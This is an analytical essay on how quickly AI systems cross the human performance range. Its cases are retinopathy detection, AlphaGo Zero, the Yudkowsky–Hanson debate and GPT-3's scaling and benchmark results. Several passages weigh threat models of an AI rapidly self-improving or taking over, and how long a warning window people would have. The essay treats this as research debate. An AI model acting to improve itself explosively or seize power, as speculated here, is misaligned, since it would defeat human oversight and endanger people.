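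In medicine, programs can be compared with better-trained people. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the back of the eye caused by high blood sugar, and doctors diagnose it from photographs. Johnson's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy* compares programs with eye specialists on sensitivity, the share of diseased cases they detect, and specificity, the share of healthy cases they clear.

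| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 14 specialists | 82% | 95% |
| First program, 1996 | 88.4% | 83.5% |
| A program from 2007 | 86% | 77% |
| A program from 2013 | 97% | 59% |
| Google's program, late 2016 | 97.5% | 93.4% |

Johnson says that programs took about ten years to go from just below expert level to slightly above it, but the dates given for those two levels are 20 years apart. The teams tested their programs on different patients and images, so the jump that the figures seem to show after two decades of little progress may not be real. Retinal Physician's *AI Screening for Diabetic Retinopathy* warns that such differences make results from separate studies hard to compare. In a more reliable test it describes, researchers ran seven algorithms on the same 311,604 images from US veterans. Sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%, and most of the algorithms did no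 better than human graders. Google's result was therefore a poor guide to how well other programs would do in clinics.

The retinopathy figures also have no novice level, which is a common gap. *AI Performance on Human Tasks* describes an attempt to answer AI Impacts' question for several tasks. Its author turned to a different question partly because researchers test some programs only against experts. A record that begins at expert level can only show a quick crossing of the human range or none at all.

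### Three days of training

AlphaGo Zero passed the entire human range in about three days of training, and AlphaZero did so in hours. People sometimes confuse these training times with the calendar times above, which are very different. Both programs' strength rose smoothly during training.

Progress that is gradual inside a laboratory can still be a jump for everyone outside it. On DeepMind's scale, the 5 kyu program GnuGo is about 3,300 Elo points below the best humans. A program that gains 3,300 points in three days improves by about 45 points an hour on average. Someone at DeepMind testing it every hour would have seen steps smaller than a typical year's progress in chess, while readers of the journal article saw the whole gain at once.

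The length of a training run is poor evidence of how long people took to invent the method. A neural network trained from scratch starts with random numbers, so any network that reaches professional level passes through every lower level during training. DeepMind trained its StarCraft program for 44 days, but StarCraft programs took about 20 years to get from beginner to professional level. A short training run is to be expected whether the field advanced steadily or in one leap.

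Training time depends on how many chips a company uses at once. OpenAI estimated that AlphaGo Zero's training would have taken a one-petaflop/s computer more than four and a half years. Training time also excludes DeepMind's work on the earlier versions of AlphaGo.

In a 2017 post for MIRI, Yudkowsky contrasted AlphaGo Zero's three days of training with the centuries humans had taken to learn to play Go as well as they do. He expected the reply that Go is a special case, because a program can get all the practice it needs by playing itself, whereas most real tasks require facts about the world that people have gathered slowly. He answered that people learn such facts from one another quite quickly, so an AI might too. He asked anyone who relied on the special-case argument to write it down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it, since being wrong would be disastrous.

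The three days show that learning can be extremely fast once somebody has found the right method and practice is easy to generate. They are weaker evidence about how fast people find such methods. If the task were AI research itself, getting better at the task would also mean getting better at finding methods. Christiano agreed in 2021 that if AI's ability to improve AI developed as AlphaZero's play had, it would happen extremely fast, but he expected this ability to grow gradually like others. He said in the published exchange that people could measure how well AI systems make further progress without human help, and that he expected continuous improvement on that measure. Yudkowsky answered with his argument about thresholds.

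### The exchange over "The Problem"

The dispute resumed in August 2025, when MIRI posted *The Problem*, an introduction to the dangers of AI, on the forum LessWrong. According to the essay, Go programs went within a year from never winning a match against the worst professionals to never losing one against the best. It also says that AIs spent little or no time at the level of top professionals before "vastly surpassing" human abilities, though the copy on MIRI's own site omits "vastly".

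AlphaGo's record supports the sentence about matches, if a match means a series of even games. But the essay also made the stronger claim that AI becomes far better than people at a narrow task as soon as it can do the task at all, or very soon afterwards. One reader replied that this was false for Go, chess, mathematics, essay writing, programming and recognising dogs in pictures. The claim is mostly true for Go if "doing the task" means beating one of the top thousand professionals, but the reader called that definition cherry-picked.

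A defender of the essay conceded much of this. The defender estimated that Go programs took about eight years to get from playing at all (around 2009) to AlphaGo Zero, that chess programs took about 40 years, and that programs that recognise dogs took about five. Language models had arguably been writing essays and code since about 2020, and they were still comparable to humans in August 2025. If this one person's rough dates are right, language models had spent at least five years in the human range, longer than ImageNet programs took to cross it.

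The defender then argued that machines can still take over a particular job suddenly. Suppose a job requires an error rate below 10%, and a skilled person achieves 5%. AlexNet could not do that job in 2012. The first network that could, in 2014 or 2015, was immediately preferable to a person because it was faster and cheaper and did not get tired. This is a good point about when employers switch to machines, but meeting a pass-or-fail requirement is weak evidence of how suddenly skill improved.

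The defender suggested that Go programs had similarly gone at once from useless as practice partners to better than any human. Another reader replied that the program Zen was already 5 amateur dan in 2011, better than the vast majority of hobbyists, and that they knew people who practised against it. This reader thought that by 2014 Zen was useful even to people preparing to qualify as professionals.

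The same reader denied that programs had crossed the professional range instantly. After AlphaGo beat Fan Hui, Lee Sedol said he could beat it, and the reader thought he was probably right at the time. DeepMind's ratings support this, since they put the October 2015 version several hundred points below the best humans. Five months later, Lee lost his match against AlphaGo but won one of the five games. The crossing was therefore not instant, though five months is little time to prepare.

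The defender offered a milder version, in which people become unable to compete within a handful of years of AI becoming competitive with professionals. One critic answered that this makes the argument for expecting an AI takeover much more complicated, because people would have a clearer warning and could use the roughly human-level systems for safety work and to guard against more powerful AI. Critics of the essay thought this might matter a lot, and one estimated that a three-year window would make a takeover about a third as likely. The essay's defenders doubted that a few years would be enough.

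Go gives some support to both estimates of the window. Programs took about five years to go from strong amateur to champion, but only about five months to go from beating a modest professional to beating one of the best. People may have years to use AI for safety research if it becomes useful at something like the amateur level, but only months if it has to match good professional researchers first.

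## How simple the systems were

Yudkowsky thought the way DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero was evidence about takeoff, regardless of how well it played. He and Hanson had disagreed in 2008 about where an AI's ability would mostly come from. Yudkowsky emphasised *architecture*, a system's overall design and how it learns, while Hanson emphasised *content*, the mass of specific knowledge and skills it holds. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, which checks the predictions in their debate, reports that Yudkowsky expected about ten more insights, perhaps with only one or two important ones, to take AI from below human level to above it. Hanson thought that most tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones.

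The disagreement matters for takeoff because a small team can have an insight before anyone else, but it can't quickly reproduce knowledge that a whole economy has built up. One team might get far ahead of the rest of the world if ability comes mostly from architecture, but if it comes mostly from content, teams will probably buy, copy and share much of what they need and stay fairly close together.

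### Yudkowsky's argument

Yudkowsky (2016) made a first version of the argument in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo’s Wins*, written during the match against Lee Sedol. He wrote that one company with a big insight had jumped ahead of everyone else, even though it had published how its October 2015 program worked. He compared AlphaGo with an earlier DeepMind system that learned dozens of Atari games from screen pixels, with no adjustment for each game. DeepMind had not needed experts on each game, and no market had developed in which different companies supplied programs for different games.

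In 2008 Hanson expected AI companies to trade components as the technology matured. Yudkowsky replied in 2016 that the technology had improved but companies still weren't trading components. As far as he knew, AlphaGo used very little of the detailed tuning in the best open-source Go programs, apart from the well-known tree search.

AlphaGo Zero strengthened Yudkowsky's case because it also did without human games. Go players have spent centuries working out tactics and *joseki*, standard sequences of moves in the corners, and experts teach them to children. AlphaGo Zero used none of this knowledge and played better than its predecessors. In an October 2017 post for MIRI, Yudkowsky used this result to argue against Hanson's claim that AI needs a large stock of accumulated knowledge in each field, which would prevent it from improving quickly in many fields at once.

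DeepMind's ratings suggest that removing the human games explains only a small part of the improvement. According to DeepMind's 2017 paper, AlphaGo Master had the same network design and learning method as AlphaGo Zero but began by learning from human games. Master was rated only 327 points below Zero but 1,119 points above AlphaGo Lee. Human knowledge was therefore unnecessary in Go, which is enough for Yudkowsky's argument, but using it had not weakened the programs much.

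That knowledge is still very useful to people. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of MIRI's post guessed that a serious player gets through about 44,000 games in a lifetime, while AlphaGo Zero needed about five million, over a hundred times as many. Other commenters objected that counting games is a poor measure of human learning, since players also study set problems and discuss positions. This suggests that people manage with so few games partly because they learn from other players. An AI might need the same help in fields where practice is slow or expensive.

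Yudkowsky's second premise was that DeepMind had pulled ahead alone. On Hanson's view, adapting AI to a particular field should take many specialised components, which companies would develop and make available to each other. AlphaGo Zero was much simpler than that. Yudkowsky wrote that if nobody else could build it, the reason must be Google's special chips, DeepMind's skill at using published ideas, or both.

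This seems to be evidence against a market in components more than against sharing in general. DeepMind took residual networks from image recognition and tree search from earlier Go programs, and volunteers later used its published method to build Leela Chess Zero. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* concludes that Hanson was right about sharing, because AI designs have become more alike since 2008 and an improvement to the standard design now helps with speech, text and images. Some readers of the post disagreed about how much knowledge AI systems can share, since developers mostly train new systems from scratch.

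The third premise was that Go programs had improved very fast because DeepMind had found a better and simpler architecture, without any AI redesigning itself. Hanson had doubted that architecture mattered so much. When Yudkowsky cited humans and chimpanzees in their debate, Hanson answered that humans had made a one-time gain by becoming able to accumulate culture. Peter McCluskey, commenting on the 2017 post, thought the evidence increasingly favoured Hanson here. He cited Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, which reports that three-year-old children do slightly worse than three-year-old chimpanzees on most parts of IQ-like tests and beat them only at social learning. If so, the human advantage may lie largely in absorbing knowledge from others.

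Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and lacked whatever makes humans so much more general. He argued that if even a general AI would have to improve slowly, one field at a time and with parts from a large market, a narrower AI should be at least as limited in these ways. He also admitted that he would have lost money betting against the speed of AlphaGo's progress, and took this to mean that reality was more extreme than his own position in the debate.

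### Hanson's replies

In his 2016 reply, Hanson compared firms with nations. One secret innovation can transform a firm that sells a few products, but it makes much less difference to a nation's output, which combines the work of many firms. If an economy consists of 1,000 equally valuable tasks and an invention doubles output in one of them, total output rises by 0.1%. A human-level general AI would have to do nearly all the mental work in an economy, so Hanson expected progress towards it to be steady, like a nation's growth. A Go program is more like an ordinary product, so AlphaGo could be a large advance by a small team and still be quite normal for software.

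The comparison fails if one invention improves most of the thousand tasks at once. Hanson agreed that this was the central issue. He wrote that one team could get ahead of the rest of the world only if small groups that share little produced innovations much larger and much more general than usual. He challenged his opponents to collect data on software projects and find a type of AI for which this was true. He did not rule out such a takeoff, but he thought it received too much attention.

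One reader objected that Hanson was equating power with economic breadth. An AI might be able to take over the world without being able to manufacture anything, just as a country with a large economy can lose to a small army. This is a reasonable objection to measuring an AI against the whole economy, because the AI would need to be good only at the tasks that give it power, though there might still be many of them.

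In 2017 Hanson responded to the simplicity of AlphaGo Zero by pointing out that computer science already had many simple, general tools that outperform people, such as methods for sorting lists and fitting a straight line to data. These tools had not brought human-level AI close. He argued that programmers solve most real problems by combining many tools, and that the main difficulty is managing the complexity that results. In a large system the many details matter more than the architecture, though architecture matters a lot within a single tool.

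Hanson therefore counted AlphaGo Zero as one more simple tool, which took the total from *N* to *N* + 1. He conceded that nobody could easily refute the view that a few more such tools would be enough. If so, the team that found the last one might gain an enormous advantage. He thought the best evidence would come from systems already strong in many fields, such as the human brain, which he considered complex.

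Several readers thought Hanson was treating AlphaGo Zero as no evidence at all. One pointed out that earlier game programs had been the kind of complex combination Hanson described, and that AlphaGo Zero had done better by removing parts. Here a new tool had replaced a combination instead of joining it, which Hanson's count of tools leaves out. Another noted that similar networks had already succeeded at image recognition and Atari games, which made AlphaGo Zero the third or fourth example of a trend. A third, who found Hanson more convincing overall, said that a long record of AI becoming more capable without becoming more complex would move them towards Yudkowsky's view.

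The readers also argued about the brain. One said that humans never evolved separate parts for physics, chemistry or computer science, so all these abilities must come from something more general. Another replied that a toolbox has no tool for building wardrobes either, but is useful for many jobs because each tool does a small part of many of them. Being good at many things could therefore come from one general mechanism or from dozens of specialised ones.

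Another reader thought the brain was simpler than it looks, because its design has to fit into the human genome, which takes up about 770 megabytes. An adult brain is far more complicated than that design, because it also contains everything the person has learned. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero's network had the same architecture before and after training, but only the trained version could play Go. A short program can produce a very complicated system because training supplies most of the detail. Much of the dispute about simplicity therefore depends on whether one looks at the code or the trained network.

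### How large innovations usually are

Hanson also had a statistical argument. A very large earthquake should not much change anyone's estimate of how often large earthquakes happen, because the estimate already allows for an occasional one. He said the same of terrorist attacks, since each day without a large attack is weak evidence that such attacks are less frequent. AlphaGo Zero was one big advance after many years of smaller ones. In a later blog post, *How Deviant Recent AI Progress Lumpiness*, he wrote that two big advances in a row would be stronger evidence.

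Hanson's post uses citations to measure how much advances vary in size. Dividing each paper's citations by the average for its field and year gives nearly the same curve in most fields. The curve is roughly *lognormal* (the logarithms of the numbers form a bell curve), so most papers get few citations and a small number get very many. Hanson reasoned that if machine learning advanced in unusually big steps, its citations should be unusually concentrated on a few papers. He didn't expect the data to show this, but said he would change his mind if they did. He later suggested checking patents too.

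Citations may be a poor measure of the size of an advance. Hanson noted that a paper's citations might depend only on its rank within its field. If researchers cite the best paper most and the second-best a little less, the distribution of citations will look the same in a field where the best paper is worth ten ordinary papers as in one where it is worth a thousand. Hanson thought this unlikely. One reader added that companies have good reason to keep their most valuable research secret, in which case citations would not reflect it.

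Another reader brought up the first nuclear bomb. It combined many small improvements, none of which could produce a nuclear explosion alone, and it exploded with the force of 22,000 tons of TNT. Small innovations can therefore lead to a sudden result when success depends on having all the parts.

Hanson gave more examples in September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*. He said that the best locomotives improved fairly smoothly from about 1800 on, and that the biggest jumps made up a small part of the total gain. He called AlphaGo a "lump", inconsistent with all teams progressing equally at all times but consistent with the previous 70 years of computing. He said he would be influenced by evidence that one large innovation had greatly improved a whole system, or by evidence of important differences in architecture between human brains and those of other primates.

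He explained in the same interview why the size of innovations affects how much warning people get. Suppose human-level AI is 200 years away on average. If it depends on a single discovery that could come at any time, the chance is about 0.5% in every year, including the next one. If it needs many small advances, the early and late ones mostly cancel out, and the total time might be within about 10% of 200 years. People would then have little reason to prepare for it to arrive next year.

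Innovations in board-game programs can differ greatly in size. A commenter on Hanson's 2016 post cited a paper about the winning program in a computer challenge at the board game Arimaa. The program had gained about 400 Elo points in a year. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many others added less. Each of the two changes to AlphaGo Zero's network added around 600 points on DeepMind's possibly inflated scale. The Arimaa program improved much as Hanson would expect, but AlphaGo Zero's progress looks more like what Yudkowsky described.

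Hanson's statistics make it plausible that large innovations are rare, but Yudkowsky's argument requires only one that is large and general enough, at a time when AI is already close to being very powerful. That may be possible even if innovations in AI follow the same distribution as in other fields.

### GPT-3 as a second case

GPT-3 is more relevant to the dispute because it could do many different things. It is a *transformer*, a standard type of neural network for text, and OpenAI gave it no separate parts for translation, arithmetic or answering questions. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* says GPT-3's architecture is probably simpler than AlphaGo's.

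In his comment on the 2017 post, Kokotajlo wrote that a simple, off-the-shelf design with a lot of computing power had beaten many kinds of specialised programs, and had then become substantially better just by being made larger. He was less sure that OpenAI was far ahead of everyone else. GPT-3 did not beat the best specialised systems on many tasks, though he would have bet on it against any other system across a range of tasks without further training. About a year later, he judged that GPT-3 had been a year or two ahead of its rivals, which fits its lead in computing power over Google's T5.

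GPT-3 was evidence against some of Hanson's specific expectations. In 2008 he spoke favourably of Cyc, a project whose staff entered facts about the world into a database by hand. He predicted that AI would be able to use Cyc well before it could use ordinary human writing. GPT-3 learned from ordinary writing, without Cyc. It was also a second case, from a different branch of AI, of a simple design replacing complicated ones. But because its lead was only a year or two, it is better evidence that simple designs can be general than that they bring large jumps.

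Yudkowsky saw GPT-3 as evidence for his side. In a 2021 conversation with Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, he said that systems like it had simpler architectures and generalised more widely than he had argued for in 2008. In *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*, a chat from early September 2021, he said he was unpleasantly surprised by how little complexity such systems needed and how fast they improved with more computing power.

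He took this to mean that fast gains could come from scaling alone, long before any AI was improving itself. But this also made it more plausible to him that AI would spend a while at interesting levels, perhaps somewhat above human ability, before self-improvement carried it much further. He was not sure such a pause would help, but it would bring his picture closer to Christiano's in one important respect, since people would have powerful AI to study before a superintelligence existed.

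In another 2021 conversation with Ngo, Yudkowsky said he had concentrated on self-improvement because it was his strongest answer to Hanson. He had overlooked that Hanson's objections might fail earlier for the more boring reason that people could get results by using thousands of chips. He still held that a smart enough AI would improve itself explosively, but said this had always been a claim about how AI would go far beyond human ability, not about how it would reach human level.

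Ngo concluded instead that if a surprise in AI research had made the self-improvement argument less important than it looked in 2008, another surprise might do the same to Yudkowsky's current arguments. Yudkowsky agreed that another revolution was possible, but he saw no reason to count on one that would make AI safer.

When Ngo and Yudkowsky discussed whether GPT-3 supported Christiano's view, Yudkowsky called it some evidence for the view of Dario Amodei, a former research leader at OpenAI, which he considered close to Christiano's. He did not think it showed that a GPT with 3 × 10^14 parameters, about 1,700 times as many as GPT-3 had, would match a human.

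Yudkowsky probably did not predict anything like GPT-3. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* reports no clear statement in the debate that simple architectures would generalise widely. Yudkowsky had said that a human-level AI could work across many fields, and that only a few insights were missing, but neither claim implies a simple design. The post gives the example of rockets, which are complicated machines even though they may depend on a few basic insights.

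Yudkowsky had also greatly underestimated how much hardware AI would need. In 2008 he guessed that a desktop computer of that year, or maybe even one from 1996, could run a mind about as smart as a human's. Hanson had said that AI succeeds when hardware becomes cheap enough to apply old methods more vigorously, which describes fairly well how OpenAI got from GPT-2 to GPT-3. A forum commenter concluded that the success of large neural networks contradicted both men and did not fall anywhere on a spectrum between their views. That seems fairer than saying that reality went further in Yudkowsky's direction.

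### Human text and the cost of scale

GPT-3 also differs from AlphaGo Zero in depending on human knowledge, since people wrote nearly all the text it learned from. In 2017, one commenter argued that a Go program can work everything out from the board and the rules, but someone who has never been to China can learn facts about it only by hearing or reading what others know. The commenter expected any general AI to depend on others' knowledge in the same way.

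This supports Hanson's view that content matters, but not his view of how machines would get it. Yudkowsky had asked in 2017 why an AI should not absorb human knowledge quickly, given that people learn it from each other. GPT-3 absorbed a great deal of written knowledge in a single training run, using one simple method and without specialists coding each field by hand. Yudkowsky was therefore right that the architecture could be simple, and Hanson was right that the system would need a great deal of content.

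Training on human text may also make progress less sudden. Through self-play, AlphaGo Zero could generate practice games at every level, including levels no human had reached. Human writing contains mostly what people already know, so learning to imitate it does not offer the same way to surpass them. In 2023 a reader of *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* wrote that the most useful AI systems relied heavily on imitating experts and mostly created no new knowledge, with game programs as the exception. A language model that learned mainly from its own attempts, with a reliable way to check them, would be more like AlphaGo Zero.

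Scaling has mixed effects on how far one team can get ahead. In the 2008 debate Yudkowsky imagined an AI in somebody's basement that found better algorithms and became vastly smarter overnight. An AI that needed much more hardware would have to buy, rent or steal it, which would take longer and be easier to notice. But high costs exclude most competitors, so the lead could stay with a handful of rich laboratories. Those laboratories can copy a simple design comparatively easily, so a leader may not keep its advantage for long.

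Whether a design is simple is therefore a separate question from whether its results improve suddenly. DeepMind used nearly the same method in Go, where it was roughly ten years ahead of the old trend, and in chess, where it was less than one year ahead. The method's simplicity can't explain that difference. The first nuclear bomb was complicated and arrived suddenly, whereas the Hex programs were simple and improved smoothly as their training compute grew. With a simple design, a team needs fewer ideas to succeed, and others can copy it more easily. The size of the jump depends more on how good the existing systems are and how quickly someone increases the resources behind the new one.

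## GPT-3's prediction error and test scores

Writers who regard GPT-3 as continuous progress mostly cite its average prediction error, or loss, while those who regard it as a jump mostly cite its abilities. Its loss was about as low as a published formula implied for a model with that much training compute. But some test scores rose from near zero in the smaller versions of GPT-3 to near perfect in the largest, and nobody had published a formula for predicting those scores.

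### The scaling law

A language model's loss is the average of −ln(*p*) over many tokens, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and one that always gave it 10% would have a loss of 2.30.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured how loss depends on resources. They trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text, and tested them on text they had kept out of the training. When a model had enough data and the best size for its compute, its loss followed the formula

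loss = (3.1 × 10^8 / *C*)^0.050,

where *C* is the training compute in petaflop/s-days. The formula held while compute grew 100-million-fold. The number 3.1 × 10^8 depends on how the researchers split text into tokens, so the exponent is the part that matters.

Using 100 times as much compute multiplies the loss by 100^(−0.050), or about 0.79, which is a reduction of about a fifth. Doubling the compute lowers the loss by only 3.4%, and halving the loss takes about a million (2^20) times as much compute. The textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes these laws as showing diminishing returns, with each doubling of model size or data lowering the loss by a few per cent.

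The details of a model's design had little effect on its loss. Kaplan and colleagues found that a wide network with six layers came within 3% of the loss of one shaped like GPT-2, which has 48 layers. They also calculated that for each tenfold increase in compute, the model should become about five times larger and train on about twice as much text. OpenAI followed this advice for GPT-3, which was much larger than earlier models but trained on fewer tokens than was usual for its size.

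*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) extended the trend by another factor of 100 in compute and found at most a slight departure from it. The formula gives a loss of about 1.76 for GPT-3's 3,640 petaflop/s-days. For a model with 1/160 of that compute, roughly GPT-2's amount, it gives about 2.27, so the loss falls by 22% between the two. These figures are only illustrations, because the formula was fitted to a different collection of text and GPT-2's training did not divide its compute most efficiently.

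The trend could easily have broken before GPT-3. Kaplan and colleagues noticed that their formulas contradicted each other at large scale, because loss cannot keep falling with compute if the amount of text grows too slowly. They estimated that the contradiction would appear at around 10,000 petaflop/s-days, give or take a factor of ten, and described that point as many orders of magnitude away. GPT-3, published four months later, was trained with an amount of compute within a factor of three of their estimate.

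Progress can be sudden even if loss falls smoothly as compute grows. If a laboratory raised its compute a millionfold overnight, its loss would halve overnight and still lie exactly on the curve. For this reason, one participant in a forum discussion argued that GPT-3 should be judged by how far it lowered the best perplexity achieved until then, regardless of what OpenAI had expected.

### The Penn Treebank record

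*Perplexity* is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely options. The Penn Treebank, a collection of text from the early 1990s, has long served as a test of perplexity. It was also one of the few such tests left for GPT-3. Brown and colleagues dropped four others because their text came from Wikipedia, which was in GPT-3's training data, and a fifth because much of its text was in the training data too. The Penn Treebank avoided this problem because it predates the modern internet.

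GPT-3 reached a perplexity of 20.5. The previous record for a model not trained on the benchmark was GPT-2's 35.8. Perplexity therefore fell by 43%, but loss fell by only 16%, from 3.58 to 3.02, so the same improvement can look like a leap or a modest gain depending on which figure is quoted. The 16% fall in loss is somewhat smaller than the 22% that the scaling law implies for web text.

Matthew Barnett, a forecaster of AI progress, plotted earlier Penn Treebank results against time and joined the online debate over Christiano and Yudkowsky's conversations in late 2021. He called GPT-3 a discontinuity, though "not a very shocking one", since ordinary progress would have reached the same level in one or two more years. Elsewhere he said that GPT-3 was not a good example of a discontinuity in perplexity. The two statements are consistent if the second refers to a large jump. A lead of one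 or two years is far below the ten that AI Impacts requires for a discontinuity. That lead also matches GPT-3's lead in compute over Google's T5, as expected if the extra compute produced the gain.

Barnett first suggested that GPT-3 had impressed people because OpenAI was good at marketing it, and then withdrew the word "marketing". The writer Gwern Branwen pointed out that OpenAI had done little more than post a paper. He wrote in *Scaling Hypothesis* (2020) that the release drew remarkably little interest from researchers at first, and that benchmark graphs give a poor idea of what working with GPT-3 is like.

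### Whether perplexity is the right measure

Gwern's main objection was that GPT-3's impact had nothing to do with its Penn Treebank score, and that nobody could have worked out from the score what the model would be able to do. He illustrated this with bits per character, a related measure that is proportional to loss for a given text. In his example, a model at 0.95 is a toy, one at 0.90 is largely useless and one at 0.80 is useful, but nobody could tell from those numbers where usefulness begins. The drop from 0.95 to 0.80 is 16%, the same as GPT-3's percentage drop in loss on the Penn Treebank.

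He said that a straight line in perplexity did not show whether learning from a few examples would appear at 100 million parameters or at 100 billion, when a model would be able to break into computers, or how much revenue a further small improvement would bring. He thought the comparison with Go favoured Barnett's side more, because a Go rating measures what players are trying to achieve, while perplexity is a stand-in for the abilities people care about.

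Kaplan and colleagues had given a similar warning before GPT-3 existed. They wrote that smooth improvements in loss "may hide seemingly qualitative changes in capability", and compared this with an economy's smooth growth, which doesn't show which inventions produced it. They also suggested why small changes in loss might matter a lot. Even a perfect model could not predict every word, so the loss has a floor above zero, and a model's distance from that floor may be more meaningful than the loss itself. Nobody knows where the floor is. If it were 1.5, a 22% fall in loss, from 2.27 to 1.76, would cut the distance from the floor by two-thirds, from 0.77 to 0.26.

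One reader offered a reasonable defence of perplexity, calling it a continuous version of Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if people cannot tell it from a human. A perfect predictor of human text could write like a human. The reader also compared the scaling law with the steady fall in the price of transistors. People who trusted that trend knew that surprising products were coming, though they could not use it to predict when the first smartphone would appear. Barnett added that Google had found a nearly linear relation between its chatbots' perplexity and how sensible and specific people judged their answers to be.

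Christiano replied that people usually extrapolate scores on the tasks they care about, not perplexity. He thought people were right to be surprised by how capable large language models were, and that the surprise was that the trends had continued when pessimists had expected them to break. Gwern had said almost the same about the pessimists. The two agreed that GPT-3 confirmed the trend, but disagreed about how much anyone could have learned from the trend in advance.

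The LAMBADA benchmark tests whether a model can supply the last word of a passage, which usually requires understanding the whole passage. Before GPT-3, doubling the size of the best models from 8 billion to 17 billion parameters had recently added only 1.5 percentage points, and one group of researchers concluded that larger hardware and data sets were "not the path forward". GPT-3 then raised the record from 68% to 76% without any examples of the task in its prompt.

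With a few examples in a fill-in-the-blank format, GPT-3 scored 86%. Part of that gain came from the format, which makes clear that the answer is a single word. Even a version of GPT-3 with 2.7 billion parameters beat the earlier 17-billion-parameter record holder in this format. But it lowered the smallest version's score by almost 20%, so the format's benefit depended on the size of the model.

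### Scores at eight sizes

OpenAI trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, all on 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues tested each version in three ways. In a *zero-shot* test the model gets only an instruction, in a *one-shot* test it also gets one worked example, and in a *few-shot* test it gets as many examples as fit in its input, usually 10 to 100.

Average scores over 42 benchmarks rose steadily with model size, and few-shot scores rose faster than zero-shot ones. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) says that the ability to do a task from a few examples was "mostly absent" in GPT-2. *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021) reports that participants in a discussion of GPT-3 found it remarkable that such abilities came merely from a larger model and more data.

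Large differences between tasks are not visible in the average. The next table gives few-shot scores, in per cent, for six of the eight versions. In the symbol task, the model has to recover a word from a string with a random character between each pair of adjacent letters. SuperGLUE is a set of eight language tests.

| Parameters | Two-digit addition | Three-digit addition | Removing symbols | SAT analogies | SuperGLUE average |
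|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 2.0 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 30.5 | 50.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 4.5 | 0.6 | 4.2 | 40.6 | 60.0 |
| 2.7 billion | 8.9 | 0.8 | 6.6 | 48.4 | 64.3 |
| 6.7 billion | 11.9 | 0.9 | 11.0 | 51.9 | 63.6 |
| 13 billion | 55.5 | 8.4 | 27.3 | 53.5 | 66.9 |
| 175 billion | 100.0 | 80.4 | 67.2 | 65.2 | 73.2 |

Scores on SuperGLUE and the analogies improve gradually, while scores on three-digit addition stay near zero until the last two rows. The jump in the last row looks more sudden than it is, because the largest version has over 13 times as many parameters as the one before it, or nearly four doublings. A model of 50 billion parameters would probably have scored in between. A large gap in size does not explain the jump in two-digit addition, where the score rose by 44 points when the model only doubled from 6.7 billion to 13 billion parameters.

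The size at which GPT-3 appears able to add also depends on how many examples the prompt includes. On two-digit addition, the 13-billion-parameter version scored 15% with no examples, 73% with one and 56% with many. The big improvement came one model size later with no examples than with one.

GPT-3 probably did not memorise its answers to the arithmetic problems. Brown and colleagues searched the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit additions in their test and found 17. They also noticed that GPT-3 often failed to carry a one, which suggests that it was attempting the calculation.

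Some abilities did not appear even at the largest size. No version could reverse the letters of a word. GPT-3 scored 49% on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, where guessing gives 50%. On a set of logical inference problems designed to make language models answer wrongly, every smaller version scored about at chance and the largest did slightly better.

GPT-3 also trailed specialised systems on many established tests. It scored 71.8% on the official SuperGLUE test, against 89% for the best system with task-specific training. But it beat specialised systems on a trivia test, with 71%, and it outscored the average college applicant, who got 57%, on SAT analogies.

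GPT-3's lead is much clearer against other general-purpose models. On a set of questions from real Google searches, GPT-2 answered about 4% correctly, while GPT-3 answered 15% under the same zero-shot conditions and 30% when given examples. GPT-3 was a very large improvement in what a single model could do without further training, but its results were mixed compared with the best score on each benchmark.

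### Predicting scores from loss

In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (2020), Lukas Finnveden plotted Brown and colleagues' scores for all eight model sizes against the models' loss. To make the tests comparable, he rescaled each score to run from random guessing to the best possible result. Scores on most benchmarks improved smoothly, and at similar rates, as the loss fell. But scores on arithmetic, unscrambling words and the adversarial inference problems hardly improved until the loss was near its lowest.

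This partly answers Gwern. A forecaster with the smaller models' results could have predicted GPT-3's scores on most established tests reasonably well, but would have badly underestimated its arithmetic. The 2020 extrapolations were made after GPT-3's results were known, but before those of larger models. Finnveden (2023) therefore compared them with the results of three later models, Google's PaLM and PaLM-2 and OpenAI's GPT-4.

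Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance* tested the approach more systematically. It fitted curves to older models' results and checked how well they predicted newer ones. Average scores over many tasks were moderately predictable from compute. Scores on single tasks were less predictable, although the curves did better than chance or a simple average. The average can therefore rise gradually while many particular abilities change unexpectedly, so it offers limited reassurance to someone worried about one dangerous ability.

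### The emergence dispute

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Jason Wei and colleagues (2022) called an ability *emergent* if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. Their examples included GPT-3's arithmetic and the test of word meanings on which GPT-3 had done no better than chance. PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, did better than chance on that test.

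Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the suddenness often comes from the scoring. An exact-answer test gives no credit for getting most of a sum right. If a problem has five steps that must all be correct, and a model gets each one right independently with probability *p*, its chance of a right answer is *p*^5. Raising *p* modestly, from 80% to 95%, more than doubles the success rate, from 33% to 77%.

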